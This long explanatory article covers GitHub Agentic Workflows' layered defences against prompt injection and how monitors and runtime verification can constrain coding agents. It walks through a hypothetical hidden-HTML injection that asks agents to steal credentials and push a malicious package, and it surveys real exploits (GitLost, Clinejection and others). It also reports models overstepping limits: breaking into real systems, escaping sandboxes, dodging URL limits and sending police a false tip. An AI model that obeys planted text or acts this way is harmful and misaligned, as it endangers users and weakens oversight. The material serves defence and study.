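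The type of record studied affects what agents appear to do. Khosravani and Mockus found that agents mostly added features in pull requests but mostly did maintenance in commits. The difference was more closely tied to how developers had deployed an agent than to which agent they used. Microsoft's .NET team reviewed ten months of pull requests by Copilot's coding agent and warns against comparing them directly with human ones, because people keep the complex work that needs judgement and give the agent more clearly bounded tasks.

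## What stops the agent from doing more than it was asked to do?

A developer can state a task's limits in a workflow's instructions, but an agent may misread them or follow a stranger's instructions instead, so GitHub enforces the most important limits outside the model.

### An agent that GitHub does not trust

According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, Agentic Workflows was designed on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels, and misuse the channels it does have. A single successful prompt injection can make even a model that isn't malicious act against the project.

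An ordinary Actions job does little to stop an agent from doing more than it was asked, because all programs in the job share one *trust domain*, meaning they can reach the same files, credentials and network. This is convenient for scripts, but an agent could search configuration files, logs and the memory of other processes for keys, then upload them or hide them in a public comment.

GitHub divides its defences into three layers. The *substrate* is the runner's virtual machine and the containers on it, which keep programs apart even if an attacker fully controls one of them. The *configuration* layer determines which programs a run contains, how they connect and which credentials each one receives. The *planning* layer splits the run into stages and controls what passes from one stage to the next. A mistake in the configuration, such as giving the agent a powerful token, can defeat the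 planning layer, and a flaw in the substrate can defeat both. GitHub's *Security Architecture* excludes covert channels and attacks on hardware or cryptography, so it does not cover an agent that leaks a secret through the timing of permitted requests.

Suppose the date library has a workflow that answers bug reports. Each new issue starts a separate run, in which an agent reads the issue and may propose one comment in reply. One user reports the leap-day crash. A second person reports the same crash but adds an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display, with instructions for any AI agent to collect the machine's credentials, send them to a web address, and advise users to install `leapday-hotfix`, a package the attacker controls.

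### Checks before the agent starts

The first checks happen when the maintainer compiles the workflow file, long before either issue arrives. The compiler rejects a header with unknown fields or values of the wrong type. It limits the placeholders that Actions fills in during a run and rejects any that would insert a secret. It fixes the version of each outside component with a *hash*, a fingerprint of one exact commit. In strict mode, it also rejects write permissions and requires an explicit list of network destinations. Developers can add three scanners, actionlint, zizmor and poutine, which look for errors, ways to gain greater privileges, and risky outside components.

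These checks are deterministic and stop many badly configured workflows from running, but they provide little information about what the agent will do. They also don't cover the instructions in the body of the file. GitHub loads those instructions for each run, so a maintainer can change them without recompiling.

The lock file also contains a hash of the original header. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the workflow checks this hash before it runs, to detect changes to the header since compilation. An attacker who can change the repository could still rewrite the whole workflow. GitHub relies on branch protection and code review to prevent that.

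When an event occurs, the first job checks whether the person who triggered it has a role that the workflow accepts. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) added rules that an organisation can set centrally, for example to stop low-trust accounts from starting any workflow. Such a rule applies even if a workflow file is too permissive, but it doesn't help the date library much, because most bug reports come from strangers.

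The next job cleans the issue's text before passing it to the agent. It removes control characters, replaces lookalike letters, and cuts the text off at half a megabyte or 65,000 lines. It also replaces links to unlisted domains with "(redacted)" and turns the angle brackets of HTML tags into parentheses. In the hostile issue, the hidden comment becomes ordinary text, but its sentences remain. The filter recognises fixed patterns, so it can't identify a malicious request in plain English. The attacker can also get a web address past it by spelling it out in words.

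### Filtering content by its author

Attackers can rephrase their instructions, split them across several fields or surround them with harmless text, so GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* recommends judging content by its origin as well as its wording. When an agent requests data from GitHub, a separate program called the *MCP gateway* assigns each item a level of trust and removes everything below the workflow's minimum before the model reads the result.

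| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, from trusted bots, and from anyone in a private repository |
| `unapproved` | Content from outside contributors, including some first-time contributors |
| `none` | Everything else, including content from accounts with no connection to the project |

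A maintainer can also block particular users, and the gateway then never passes their content to the agent, whatever the setting. By default, the minimum is `approved` on public repositories, and private repositories have no filter.

At the default setting, the gateway would withhold both reports of the leap-day crash. A maintainer could read the honest one and add a label that raises it to `approved`. Requiring this approval suits a workflow that repairs faults the maintainers have already confirmed, but a workflow that answers new reports has to accept text from strangers. The date library's maintainer therefore sets the minimum to `none`, and the filter admits both issues because it cannot distinguish an honest stranger from a hostile one. GitHub advises against applying the outputs of such a workflow without review, but the maintainer lets the agent's comments be posted without it.

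Integrity filtering is based on a formal model called *decentralised information flow control*. Every item of data and every agent has a set of secrecy tags, *S*, which record where information came from, and a set of integrity tags, *I*, which record how far to trust it. An agent *a* may read an item *r* only if

*S*(*r*) ⊆ *S*(*a*) and *I*(*r*) ⊇ *I*(*a*),

and may write to *r* only if

*S*(*r*) ⊇ *S*(*a*) and *I*(*r*) ⊆ *I*(*a*).

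Under the read rule, an agent can read an item only if it has clearance for the item and the item is at least as trustworthy as the agent requires. The write rule keeps secrets from spreading. An agent with clearance for a private repository carries that repository's secrecy tag. A public issue doesn't have the tag, so the agent can't write there. A deterministic program compares the sets of tags without interpreting them. A separate program with GitHub-specific logic assigns the tags.

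When GitHub Next published its account, the product enforced integrity but only tracked secrecy, so it did not prevent leaks from one repository to another. Rojas reports that the October release added "enclaves", which GitHub designed to prevent such leaks in workflows that span several repositories.

The filter also treats an attacker's comments as `approved` if the attacker has stolen a maintainer's account. Copilot is on GitHub's built-in list of trusted bots, so text it writes after reading a stranger's issue can rank above the issue itself.

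An agent's saved notes could carry untrusted text into a later run. GitHub therefore keeps the notes from each trust level in a separate Git branch. A run can read notes from higher levels but not from lower ones, so an agent that answers strangers can't plant instructions for one that works only with merged code.

### Confining the agent's commands

The agent works inside a *container*, which gives a group of programs its own view of the files and network but shares the operating system's *kernel*, the core that controls the hardware. Coding agents often break in an empty container because they need compilers and other tools already installed on the runner. GitHub therefore gives the agent read-only access to much of the runner's file system and hides the contents of selected folders by placing empty folders over them. The agent can use the installed tools and write to a few folders, including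 one for temporary files, but it can't change the rest of the system.

Container isolation prevents a compromised agent from tampering with the programs that guard it. This protection is deterministic, but it depends on the kernel and the container software having no exploitable flaw. The small virtual machines that GitHub introduced in October provide a stronger barrier because each has its own kernel. Neither kind of isolation restricts what the agent does with the tools and files it can reach.

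A *firewall* limits where the agent can send data. All web traffic passes through a proxy server in another container, which forwards requests only to domains that the workflow allows. The setup program gives up its permission to change the network rules before it starts the agent, so the agent doesn't inherit it. Developers can allow single domains or ready-made groups, such as the sites that Python packages come from. When the agent in the hostile run tries to contact the attacker's server, the proxy blocks the request. But the proxy doesn't interpret the data, so it might not stop an agent from sending a stolen file to an allowed site that accepts uploads.

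The agent also has few secrets it could leak. It needs a key to use its language model, but GitHub keeps the key in a separate *API proxy*, which adds it to the agent's requests. The MCP gateway likewise holds the credentials for outside tools. It runs each tool server in its own container and can limit the agent to chosen functions, so an agent may be able to search code but not delete the repository. In the hostile run, the agent prints all its environment variables but finds neither the model key, which the proxy holds, nor the project's publishing password, which the workflow never uses.

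An attacker can use a key indirectly even if it stays secret. GitHub warns that the API proxy doesn't reliably distinguish the agent from other code in the agent's container, so a malicious program there could send its own requests to the model at the project's expense. A developer can also deliberately give the agent a secret, for example to let it query a company database, and the proxy and gateway can't hide that secret from the agent.

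### Proposals instead of writes

An agent without secrets could still flood a project with pointless issues or post offensive links. Safe outputs reduce this risk by allowing the agent only to propose changes. The agent submits each proposal as a structured record with fields such as the text and the issue number, and a program checks the record's format before saving it.

According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent can by default post at most one comment, open one issue or open one pull request per run, but it can close up to ten pull requests. If the header lists no outputs, the agent can still open one issue. These limits are deterministic and hold even if an attacker completely controls the agent. In the date library's workflow, the maintainer allows only comments, so no prompt injection can make safe outputs close an issue.

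However, some permitted outputs let an agent set off actions well beyond its own run. Despite GitHub's February assurance about merges, the list now includes an experimental output that merges a pull request automatically once it meets certain conditions. Other outputs start further workflows or approve a workflow run that is waiting for permission.

In the honest run, the agent proposes a comment that thanks the user by name, confirms the crash and links to the faulty line on GitHub. In the other run, the agent follows the hidden instructions and proposes a comment saying that a fix is available and that users should install `leapday-hotfix`. Each agent proposes one comment, as the header allows.

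Before the run saves these proposals, another step searches its files for the values of any secrets the workflow refers to and replaces each one with its first three characters and a row of asterisks. This deterministic step runs even if the agent fails, and it catches simple accidents, such as a key in an error message. But it looks only for exact matches, so, like GitHub's log filter, it can miss a password in altered form. It would also miss a password left in the code, unless the developer added a rule for it. Neither comment here contains a secret.

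### A second model as a guard

The *threat-detection job* is the only standard defence that depends on a model's judgement. A second AI agent receives the proposals, any code changes and the workflow's original context, with instructions to look for attacks. It has no write permission and doesn't share the first agent's working environment. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, it answers three yes-or-no questions, about prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, and gives its reasons. A single "yes", or a failure of the job itself, blocks every proposed write.

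The detector should pass the comment with the link to the faulty line. The comment about `leapday-hotfix` is harder to judge, because maintainers do sometimes tell users to install a temporary fix. The detector may flag it because the advice came from instructions in the issue, or because the package has nothing to do with the project. But the detector also reads text the attacker has influenced, which can include instructions aimed at the detector. By default it uses the same AI engine as the first agent, so it may have the same weaknesses. GitHub's documentation doesn't report how often the detector misses attacks or raises false alarms.

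Developers can add conventional scanners, such as TruffleHog for leaked keys and Semgrep for suspicious code. These follow fixed rules, but a developer can still connect them wrongly. GitHub's documentation includes an example that adds Llama Guard, a model that labels text "safe" or "unsafe". The sample code checks whether the answer contains "safe", but "unsafe" also contains it, so the code would approve either verdict.

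Someone with admin or maintainer access can overrule the detector by *replaying* a blocked run, which applies its saved proposals as though the run had succeeded. This is useful after a false alarm, but a maintainer who replays a run without reading the detector's reasons could publish the attack.

A project can also require a person to approve the changes after the detector finishes. GitHub's servers, not the agent's workflow instructions, enforce the pause. The date library's maintainer would then see the strange package name before any user did, but would also have to read every harmless reply.

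### The last checks on a comment

Once the detector has approved the proposals, a job with write permission processes them in seven steps. Suppose the detector has missed the attack:

| Step | Comment about the faulty line | Comment about `leapday-hotfix` |
|---|---|---|
| Check the format | Valid | Valid |
| Count the proposals | One, within the limit | One, within the limit |
| Clean the text | The user's name stays because the user opened the issue | Nothing to remove |
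| Filter links | The link to GitHub stays | No link to remove |
| Check the target repository | The date library | The date library |
| Resolve references to new items | None | None |
| Send the change to GitHub | Posted | Posted |

A proposal that fails any of the first six steps doesn't reach GitHub. If the hostile agent had proposed fifty comments, the job would have rejected all of them at the second step. It would also have redacted a link to the attacker's website, removed any hidden HTML comments, and blocked a post to another repository that the header didn't list. These deterministic rules catch many kinds of abuse, but they don't catch `leapday-hotfix` because it is an ordinary word in a well-formed sentence.

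GitHub acknowledges in its specification that an agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits, and recommends monitoring and periodic review. By default, the job also adds a footer linking to the workflow run, so readers can see that an AI agent wrote the comment. Some readers may still install the package before a maintainer deletes the comment.

### Logs at every boundary

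The maintainer can use the logs to work out what happened. The firewall records the domains the agent tried to reach, the API proxy records details of its requests to the model, and the gateway records its tool calls. The gateway also lists each item the integrity filter withheld, with its author and the reason. Monitoring inside the container also covers sensitive actions such as reading environment variables.

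In the hostile run, the logs would record the agent searching for credentials and the firewall blocking its request to the attacker's server. This is useful evidence, but recording an action doesn't stop it, and the maintainer may not read the logs until a user complains. GitHub's engineers see each logging point as a place where a future version could also intervene.

### What a developer can switch off

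These protections depend on how a developer configures the workflow. When the product became generally available, InfoQ reported that the protections did not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. GitHub calls these "separate trust boundaries" in its documentation and warns that the list of safe outputs doesn't constrain them.

The workflow from `kubestellar/console` illustrates the first problem because it has a write permission it doesn't need. If its agent used that permission to post a comment directly, the comment would never become a proposal, so it would bypass the output limits, the text filters and the threat-detection job.

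A *custom job* is one that a developer writes and adds to the workflow, for example to publish a website or send a report to a company's chat service. It has whatever credentials the developer gives it. If its script inserts the agent's text into a command without proper precautions, an attacker may be able to run commands with those credentials and make changes that the read-only agent could not make itself.

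Developers can also turn off individual defences. The setting `threat-detection: false` removes the second model's check. According to GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration*, `sandbox.agent: false` disables the agent's firewall but leaves the MCP gateway running. Two agentic workflows can therefore have very different protections. GitHub advises developers to inspect the compiled lock file, which shows the permissions and jobs a run will have.

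Even with every default in place, GitHub examines the agent's proposed writes only after the agent has finished. During the run, it restricts the agent's reads and commands but doesn't check whether each one makes sense for the task. The gateway checks requests for GitHub data against fixed lists and trust levels, and the firewall checks destinations. Neither checks whether an agent answering a bug report has a reason to print its environment variables and then contact an unknown server. That sequence was a stronger sign of an attack than the polite comment that followed, but the detector had to rely mainly on the comment because, by default, it receives the proposed writes and not a full record of the agent's commands.

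## Where have these limits failed?

The attack on the date library is invented, but security researchers have demonstrated similar attacks on products from GitHub, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. In February 2026 an attacker published an unauthorised version of a popular coding tool, probably after manipulating the agent that sorted the tool's issues. Agents have also broken into other organisations' computers without anyone trying to trick them.

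### Three conditions for a leak

A stranger can steal data through an agent that reads text the stranger can write, has access to valuable data, and can send that data out. In *PromptPwnd*, a report for the security company Aikido, Daelman found this combination in workflows that used agents from several companies. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the leak but makes the agent less useful.

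A company that owns the date library and also has private repositories could stop the library's agent from reading strangers' text. The Actions versions of Claude Code and Codex come close to this by default, because they run only when someone with write permission triggers them. But the agent would then ignore genuine reports of the leap-day crash until a maintainer triggered it, which defeats the purpose of a workflow that answers the public. Developers can turn off the write-permission requirement, but Daelman calls doing so in Claude Code "extremely dangerous".

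The company could instead keep everything valuable out of the agent's reach. If the agent can read only the public repository and has no credentials, a hostile issue can at worst make it publish what anyone can already see. The agent could still diagnose the date library's crash from public code, but it couldn't check whether the same crash affects the company's private billing software.

Closing the channel would mean no comments, no pushes and no web access. The agent could still write a report for the maintainers, but the user who reported the crash would get no answer until one of them replied. A compromise is to narrow the channel. A comment can hold a whole file, but an agent that may only apply up to three of the project's twenty labels has 1,351 possible outputs, so each run can reveal about ten bits of information, less than two characters of a random password.

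A person could also approve each comment before it appears. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but people who almost always click "yes" are likely to read less carefully.

### What researchers have demonstrated

Daelman's team tested the agent that sorted issues in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI agent. The team used a private copy with test credentials. Google's developers had passed each issue's text to the workflow in a way that kept it from running as a command, but the model still read the text. A hostile issue made the model write two credentials into that same issue.

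Restricting who can start an agent doesn't help if a trusted person starts it on a stranger's text. The Hacker News describes RoguePilot, a flaw that Orca Security found in Codespaces, GitHub's online programming environments. When a developer opened an environment from an issue, Copilot automatically received the issue's description as a prompt. The developer had permission to use Copilot, but a stranger might have written the description.

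Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University exploited a similar gap in one of three attacks called Comment and Control. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, the attack required someone at the project to assign a hostile issue to Copilot. GitHub had removed credentials from the environment in which Copilot ran commands, scanned its output for secrets and put it behind a firewall. But the agent could still read the credentials from a neighbouring process, the scanner didn't recognise them, and the firewall let them out in an ordinary push to GitHub.

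SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that, four months later, Novee Security found that Gemini CLI's agent could also read credentials from a neighbouring process. GitHub Agentic Workflows reduces this risk by keeping the model's key in a separate container. Novee also found that a Codex agent could leave a file that changed what a second agent did, so a stranger's text could influence an agent that had never read it.

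| Findings | Product | Access involved | What was exposed | Vendor's response | Real attack known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPwnd (late 2025) | Gemini CLI, with similar risks in Claude Code, Codex and GitHub AI Inference | Gemini key, Google Cloud token, and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests | Test credentials for Gemini and GitHub | Google fixed its repository within four days | Probably: the attack on Cline, described below, fits the pattern |
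| RoguePilot (February 2026) | Copilot in Codespaces | A GitHub token with power over the repository | The token | Microsoft patched the flaw | None reported |
| Comment and Control (April 2026) | Claude Code Security Review, Gemini CLI Action and Copilot | Model keys and GitHub tokens | Keys for Claude and Gemini, GitHub tokens, and a Copilot token | Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity. Google paid $1,337. GitHub paid $500 and called its flaw a known limitation of the architecture | None reported |
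| GitLost (July 2026) | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Read access to an organisation's public and private repositories | A file from a private repository | No code fix in July | None confirmed by 7 September |
| Novee Security's findings (August 2026) | Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex | Credentials on the runner and, for Codex, files that lasted between agents' runs | Credentials, control of the runner, and influence over a second agent | All three companies issued fixes | None reported, but more than 100 public repositories had similar setups |

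These demonstrations prove that an attack can work on a particular setup, but they don't measure how many projects are vulnerable or how often an attempt would succeed. Several of the companies that publish them also sell security products. Daelman wrote that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected, but that only some of the workflows had a confirmed attack route.

### When read access is enough

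GitLost matters most for GitHub Agentic Workflows because the attacker didn't need the agent to have write permission. Levi's *GitLost* describes how a team at Noma Security tested a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The token GitHub normally creates for a job doesn't allow this, so a developer has to deliberately give such a workflow broader access.

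The team posted an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent then fetched the README file, a project's introductory page, from one public and one private repository and posted both files in a public comment. Levi writes that an attacker would need no credentials or coding skills. GitHub had guardrails against such leaks, but after repeated attempts the team found a wording that got past them.

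GitHub's controls on writing would mostly allow this comment. The agent changed nothing in the private repository and proposed a single comment, in a valid format, on the issue it had been asked to answer. A README usually contains ordinary prose, so a search for passwords would find nothing to remove. The comment was harmful only because its text came from a private repository, which a program that checks the comment alone cannot detect. The threat-detection model might flag the text as confidential, but private text often looks just like public text.

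Read access across an organisation also changes who is responsible for its secrets. If the date library's agent can read 200 private repositories, anyone who can open an issue on the library may be able to use the agent to read them too. The payroll repository's team may have configured its own workflows carefully and never heard of the date library, but the safety of its code still depends on the most exposed workflow that can read it.

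The write rule of information flow control would block the leak however the attacker worded the issue, because an agent that can read a private repository couldn't post on a public issue. But the rule would also block harmless replies, such as telling the user that a fix is due next week if the agent learned this from a private repository. GitHub released its enclaves, which are meant to stop such leaks, almost four months after Levi's report.

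The Next Web's *GitLost* reported Noma's view that no code change could fix the flaw, and added that GitHub had not documented it. Noma is probably right that no patch can make a model reliably ignore hostile text. But a developer can prevent this leak by removing either the agent's access to private repositories or its ability to comment in public.

Developers had also had more than a year's warning. According to BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025), Invariant Labs showed in May 2025 that a malicious issue could make an agent leak private repositories through GitHub's MCP integration. BeyondMachines advised giving an agent access only to the repositories it needed. Cross (2026) notes in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that, as of 7 September 2026, nobody had confirmed a real attack using GitLost.

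### Attacks on real projects

The best-documented real attack hit Cline, an open-source coding agent whose developers had celebrated five million installations. The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* that on 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a Claude agent to sort new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run any command. When Khan tested the workflow in a copy of the repository, Claude followed the instructions in his hostile issue every time.

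The maintainers had restricted the agent's GitHub token, and the only secret the agent held directly was a key for Claude. However, workflows in the same repository could share a *cache*, a store of files that saves later jobs from downloading them again. Cline's nightly release job used files from this cache and held credentials that could publish Cline's main releases as well as its nightly ones. Whoever controlled the agent could tamper with the cache and wait for the release job to use it.

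Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow that day and replaced its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still worked. On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), says that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the release contained no malicious code. Version 2.3.0 remained the current version for about eight hours.

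It is less certain that the attacker got the token through the agent. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, but he could say only that the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious way in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a reconstruction of the attack, states as fact that the attacker found Khan's public test and used it against Cline. In the AI Incident Database, the attacker only "reportedly" used prompt injection. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the weakness to prompt injection combined with excessive permissions. Better filtering might have stopped a hostile issue, but separating the two jobs would have protected the publishing credentials even if the filter had failed.

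Attackers have also targeted GitHub workflows without using AI agents. On 1 September 2026 someone posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments containing hidden commands to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes. Owen (2026) reports in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* that the posts targeted conventional workflows that insert text from such posts directly into a command. Researchers found evidence in two cases that the commands ran.

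A much larger attack began on 10 November. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories. The attacker's program ran in more than 1,800 repositories and sent out their secrets. It then removed its changes, the workflow run and the logs within a minute.

The short list of known attacks through agents is weak evidence that agents are safe, because attackers still have easier methods and a project may never find out how a thief obtained its credentials.

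### Failures without an attacker

An agent can exceed its limits even if nobody tries to manipulate it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to find a secret on a practice machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally stop Claude from helping with cyberattacks.

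In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that the internet was simulated, despite clear evidence that it was real. Anthropic reran parts of the test with stronger signs that the systems were real, but the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

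The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to quit eight times. Unable to quit, the model broke into an unrelated organisation's machine. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised its target was real, but continued in most reruns.

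Anthropic attributes these incidents to the models' tendencies to interpret evidence in ways that justify continuing and to pursue a task despite possible harm. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, because the models in the incidents had instructions to attack something. But its follow-up tests included ordinary software engineering and server maintenance. In these simulated tasks, Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did better on this test, though Anthropic cautions that models may behave differently when they suspect a simulation.

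In October, Anthropic reported milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Most involved a model working around an obstacle when it should have stopped, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the server and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation. Another model submitted a real government form after losing access to the practice copy.

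Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It was instructed to perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages without logging in or sharing personal information, but nobody had told it not to submit forms. The police marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic didn't discover it for more than two months. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic judged the cases in its report to have had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic has since moved some tests offline and built software to detect and block such actions, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

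These failures came from the agents' own decisions. There was no hostile text, so filtering it out would not have prevented them. Suppose the date library's maintainer asks an agent to make a failing test pass. Everything the agent reads comes from trusted colleagues, so the integrity filter lets it all through. If the agent can't find the fault, it might change the test to skip 29 February, or look for a credential that gives it more access.

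Agents may bypass a defence against prompt injection while trying to complete a legitimate task. Anthropic limits the length of URLs in some of its tools, partly to prevent these attacks, but several Claude models got around the limit with free URL shorteners.

Limits on access can help whether or not there is an attacker. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But some tasks require access that an agent can misuse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

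If an agent needs dangerous access, a person or another system has to judge how the agent uses that access. Anthropic tested whether Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model checks each proposed action before it runs, would have stopped three of the four incidents. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that run looked like a normal exercise. A separate monitor, which reads records after the run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the records, leaving only its instructions, tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

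## What would it take to verify an agent's actions as they happen?

When Anthropic tested auto mode on its own incidents, a second model judged whether each action looked acceptable. A developer can instead write an exact rule and have a program check the record of the run against it. Computer scientists have done this with ordinary software for more than twenty years and call it *runtime verification*.

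### From programs to agents

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines runtime verification as checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. A program called a *monitor* reads the run so far and returns a verdict. It can work online, while the system is running, or offline, on a saved record. *Model checking*, an older technique, covers every run that a mathematical model of the system allows, whereas a monitor covers only the runs that happen but doesn't need a model. Leucker and Schallhart therefore recommend runtime verification for systems whose environment can't be described precisely in advance, and coding agents on public repositories are such systems.

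*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents. A developer defines the states an agent can be in, such as "collecting information" or "trying to fix the bug", and AgentGuard counts how often each action leads from one state to another. It uses these counts to build and update a *Markov decision process*, a model of how likely each outcome of an action is. In Koohestani's example, a program-repair agent that has formed a hypothesis searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25%. AgentGuard can then estimate the agent's chance of fixing the bug and how many more steps it will need, so a developer can stop a run that is probably stuck in a loop. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani gives no figures for how many failures it catches.

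Such a forecast can't show whether a particular merge is acceptable. An agent that waits for approval before 99% of its merges may still skip it before the next one. To catch that, a developer needs a rule about the order of events. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most researchers who verify agents write such rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what happens before or after another event, or at all times.

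### Traces, rules and three verdicts

Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, the paper on the library that Sharma presented, define the basic terms. A *trace* τ is the text of an agent's run, divided into steps *r*<sub>0</sub>, *r*<sub>1</sub>, … , *r*<sub>*m*</sub>. Each step is one unit, such as a tool call or a piece of reasoning. The *partial trace* τ<sub>≤*k*</sub> contains everything up to step *k*. A *rule* π gives every partial trace one of three verdicts:

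π(τ<sub>≤*k*</sub>) ∈ {T, F, U}

T means that the trace satisfies the rule, F that it violates the rule, and U that it doesn't yet contain enough information to tell. A *policy* is a set of rules π<sub>1</sub>, … , π<sub>*n*</sub>. A trace *complies* with the policy if

π<sub>*j*</sub>(τ<sub>≤*k*</sub>) ≠ F for every rule *j* and every step *k*.

A trace that violates a rule at step 12 therefore doesn't comply, even if the agent repairs the damage at step 13.

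The third verdict is necessary because a monitor checks a run before it has finished. Suppose an agent must run the tests before it opens a pull request, and so far it has only read two files. The monitor can't return "satisfied", because the agent might open the pull request next, or "violated", because it might run the tests next. Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor should return a definite verdict as soon as no later event could change it, and not before. In this example, the verdict becomes T when the agent runs the tests, or F if it opens the pull request first, and either verdict then holds for the rest of the run.

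By this definition, a trace also complies if every verdict is still U at the end. Bhat and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition for the agent's final answer, which the system gives only if the trace satisfies every rule. Otherwise, the system abstains.

### An approval for the wrong commit

Suppose the date library's maintainers adopt a rule that a commit may enter the default branch only if that exact commit has passed the tests and a maintainer other than its author has approved it. An agent fixes the leap-day crash in commit 1. The tests pass, and Ana, a maintainer, approves the fix. The agent then pushes commit 2, which also changes how the library reads time zones, and asks GitHub to merge the result.

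| Event | Does the pull request have an approval? | Does the rule allow a merge of the latest commit? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pushes commit 1 | No | No, it has no test result or approval |
| The tests pass on commit 1 | No | No, it has no approval |
| Ana approves commit 1 | Yes | Yes |
| The agent pushes commit 2 | Yes | No, it has no test result or approval |
| The agent asks to merge commit 2 | Yes | No, so the merge would violate the rule |

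A check that requires only an approval on the pull request allows the merge, even though Ana has never seen the new time-zone code. Running the tests on commit 2 wouldn't be enough to satisfy the rule, because Ana's approval applies only to commit 1.

A GitHub pull request can stay approved after its code changes, because dismissing outdated approvals is an optional setting, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. With the setting on, GitHub records the diff that the reviewer approved and requires a new approval if the diff changes. A project can instead keep earlier approvals and require someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it. GitHub considers dismissal safer for projects worried about someone "hijacking" an approved pull request. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, a guide to securing open-source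 projects, warns that an attacker could add dangerous code just before the merge.

GitHub closed a similar gap in its own checks in June 2023. Until then, according to its *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), GitHub could combine approvals from separate pull requests, so code could enter a protected branch without an approved pull request.

### The rule as a formula

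The maintainers can write their rule in *first-order temporal logic*, which Basin, Klaedtke and Müller, in *Policy Monitoring in First-Order Temporal Logic*, used to monitor security and compliance policies. "First-order" means that a formula can refer to individual things, such as a particular commit or person:

□ ∀*c* ∀*a* ( merge(*c*, *a*) → ( ◆ passed(*c*) ∧ ∃*m* ( *m* ≠ *a* ∧ ◆ approved(*c*, *m*) ) ) )

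| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | At every point in the run |
| ∀*c* ∀*a* | For every commit *c* and every author *a* |
| merge(*c*, *a*) | Commit *c*, written by *a*, is about to enter the protected branch |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true as well |
| ◆ | Now or at some earlier point in the run |
| passed(*c*) | The tests pass on commit *c* |
| ∧ | And |
| ∃*m* | There is at least one maintainer *m* for whom the following is true |
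| *m* ≠ *a* | The maintainer isn't the author |
| approved(*c*, *m*) | Maintainer *m* approves commit *c* |

For the last event in the example, *c* is commit 2 and *a* is the agent, so the left side of the arrow is true. The record contains passed(1) and approved(1, Ana), but neither passed(2) nor an approval of commit 2. The right side is therefore false, and the merge violates the rule. Because the rule repeats the letter *c*, the test result and the approval must both be for the commit that the agent wants to merge.

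*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses formulas of the same shape for other risky actions, such as deleting data without approval. Its *metric* version of the logic can also set time limits. For example, the date library's maintainers could require an approval from the past 24 hours.

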